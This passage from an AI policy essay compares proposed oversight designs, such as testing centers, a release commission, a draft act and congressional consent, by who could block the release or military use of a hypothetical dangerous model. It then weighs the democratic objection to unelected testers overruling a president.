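Suppose a developer finishes a model that can plan attacks on power grids. Government testers break its safeguards in an afternoon and advise against release. The Pentagon wants the model for its own operations, a public fund owns 5% of the developer, and the president wants the release to go ahead.

The developer could always hold the model back. The president's officials could also block it, as they did with Anthropic's models in June, and the Pentagon could decide not to use it. The table shows who else could stop it under each design.

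| Design | Who else could stop public release | Who else could stop military use |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center with a legal basis and more money | Nobody | Nobody |
| Duty to publish findings | Nobody | Nobody |
| Testing center moved to Energy, with no new powers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Commission that must approve each release | Commissioners, until the president replaces enough of them | Nobody, unless the law covers government use |
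| Incident investigator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Pentagon test director, with a gate for AI | Nobody | The director, by withholding a satisfactory test result |
| Draft Great American AI Act | A court, if an attorney general shows that the developer broke the rules | Nobody |
| Outside assessors for the NSA's review | Nobody | Nobody |
| Consent of Congress | Nobody | Either chamber, but only for uses on the restricted list |

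A duty to publish could still affect the outcome, because customers might refuse the model once the finding was public, and the developer might decide to fix it. But the public fund's stake would give officials a reason to delay the finding as well as ignore it.

State attorneys general would be the hardest for the president to control, because he can't fire them. Under the draft act, a verifier could refer a violation to one of them, who could ask a judge to stop the release. But if the developer's framework allowed the release, the developer might not have broken any rule.

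### The democratic objection

Some people would object to any design that lets unelected experts overrule an elected president. Roberts argues in *Trump v. Slaughter* that when one person is in charge, voters know whom to blame and fire. He also doubts that insulated agencies are free of politics, because they often become more dependent on Congress instead. The Pentagon's test office is a partial example, since its strongest defenders have been members of Congress.

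His argument is strongest when the decision involves competing values. Voters may reasonably accept some risk of cyberattacks in return for better medicine or a stronger military, and testers have no special authority to make that choice for them. The argument is much weaker as a reason to let a president control what the testers report. Whether they broke a model's safeguards is a question of fact, and voters can't judge a president's decision to release the model if he has hidden the answer. A duty to publish the test results would therefore make the president more accountable while leaving the decision to him.

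Facts and values can be hard to separate. Testers who call a model "unsafe" have also judged how much danger is too much, and so have made part of the political choice. Congress could instead set that threshold and ask the testers only whether a model exceeds it, but it would have to update the threshold as models improved.
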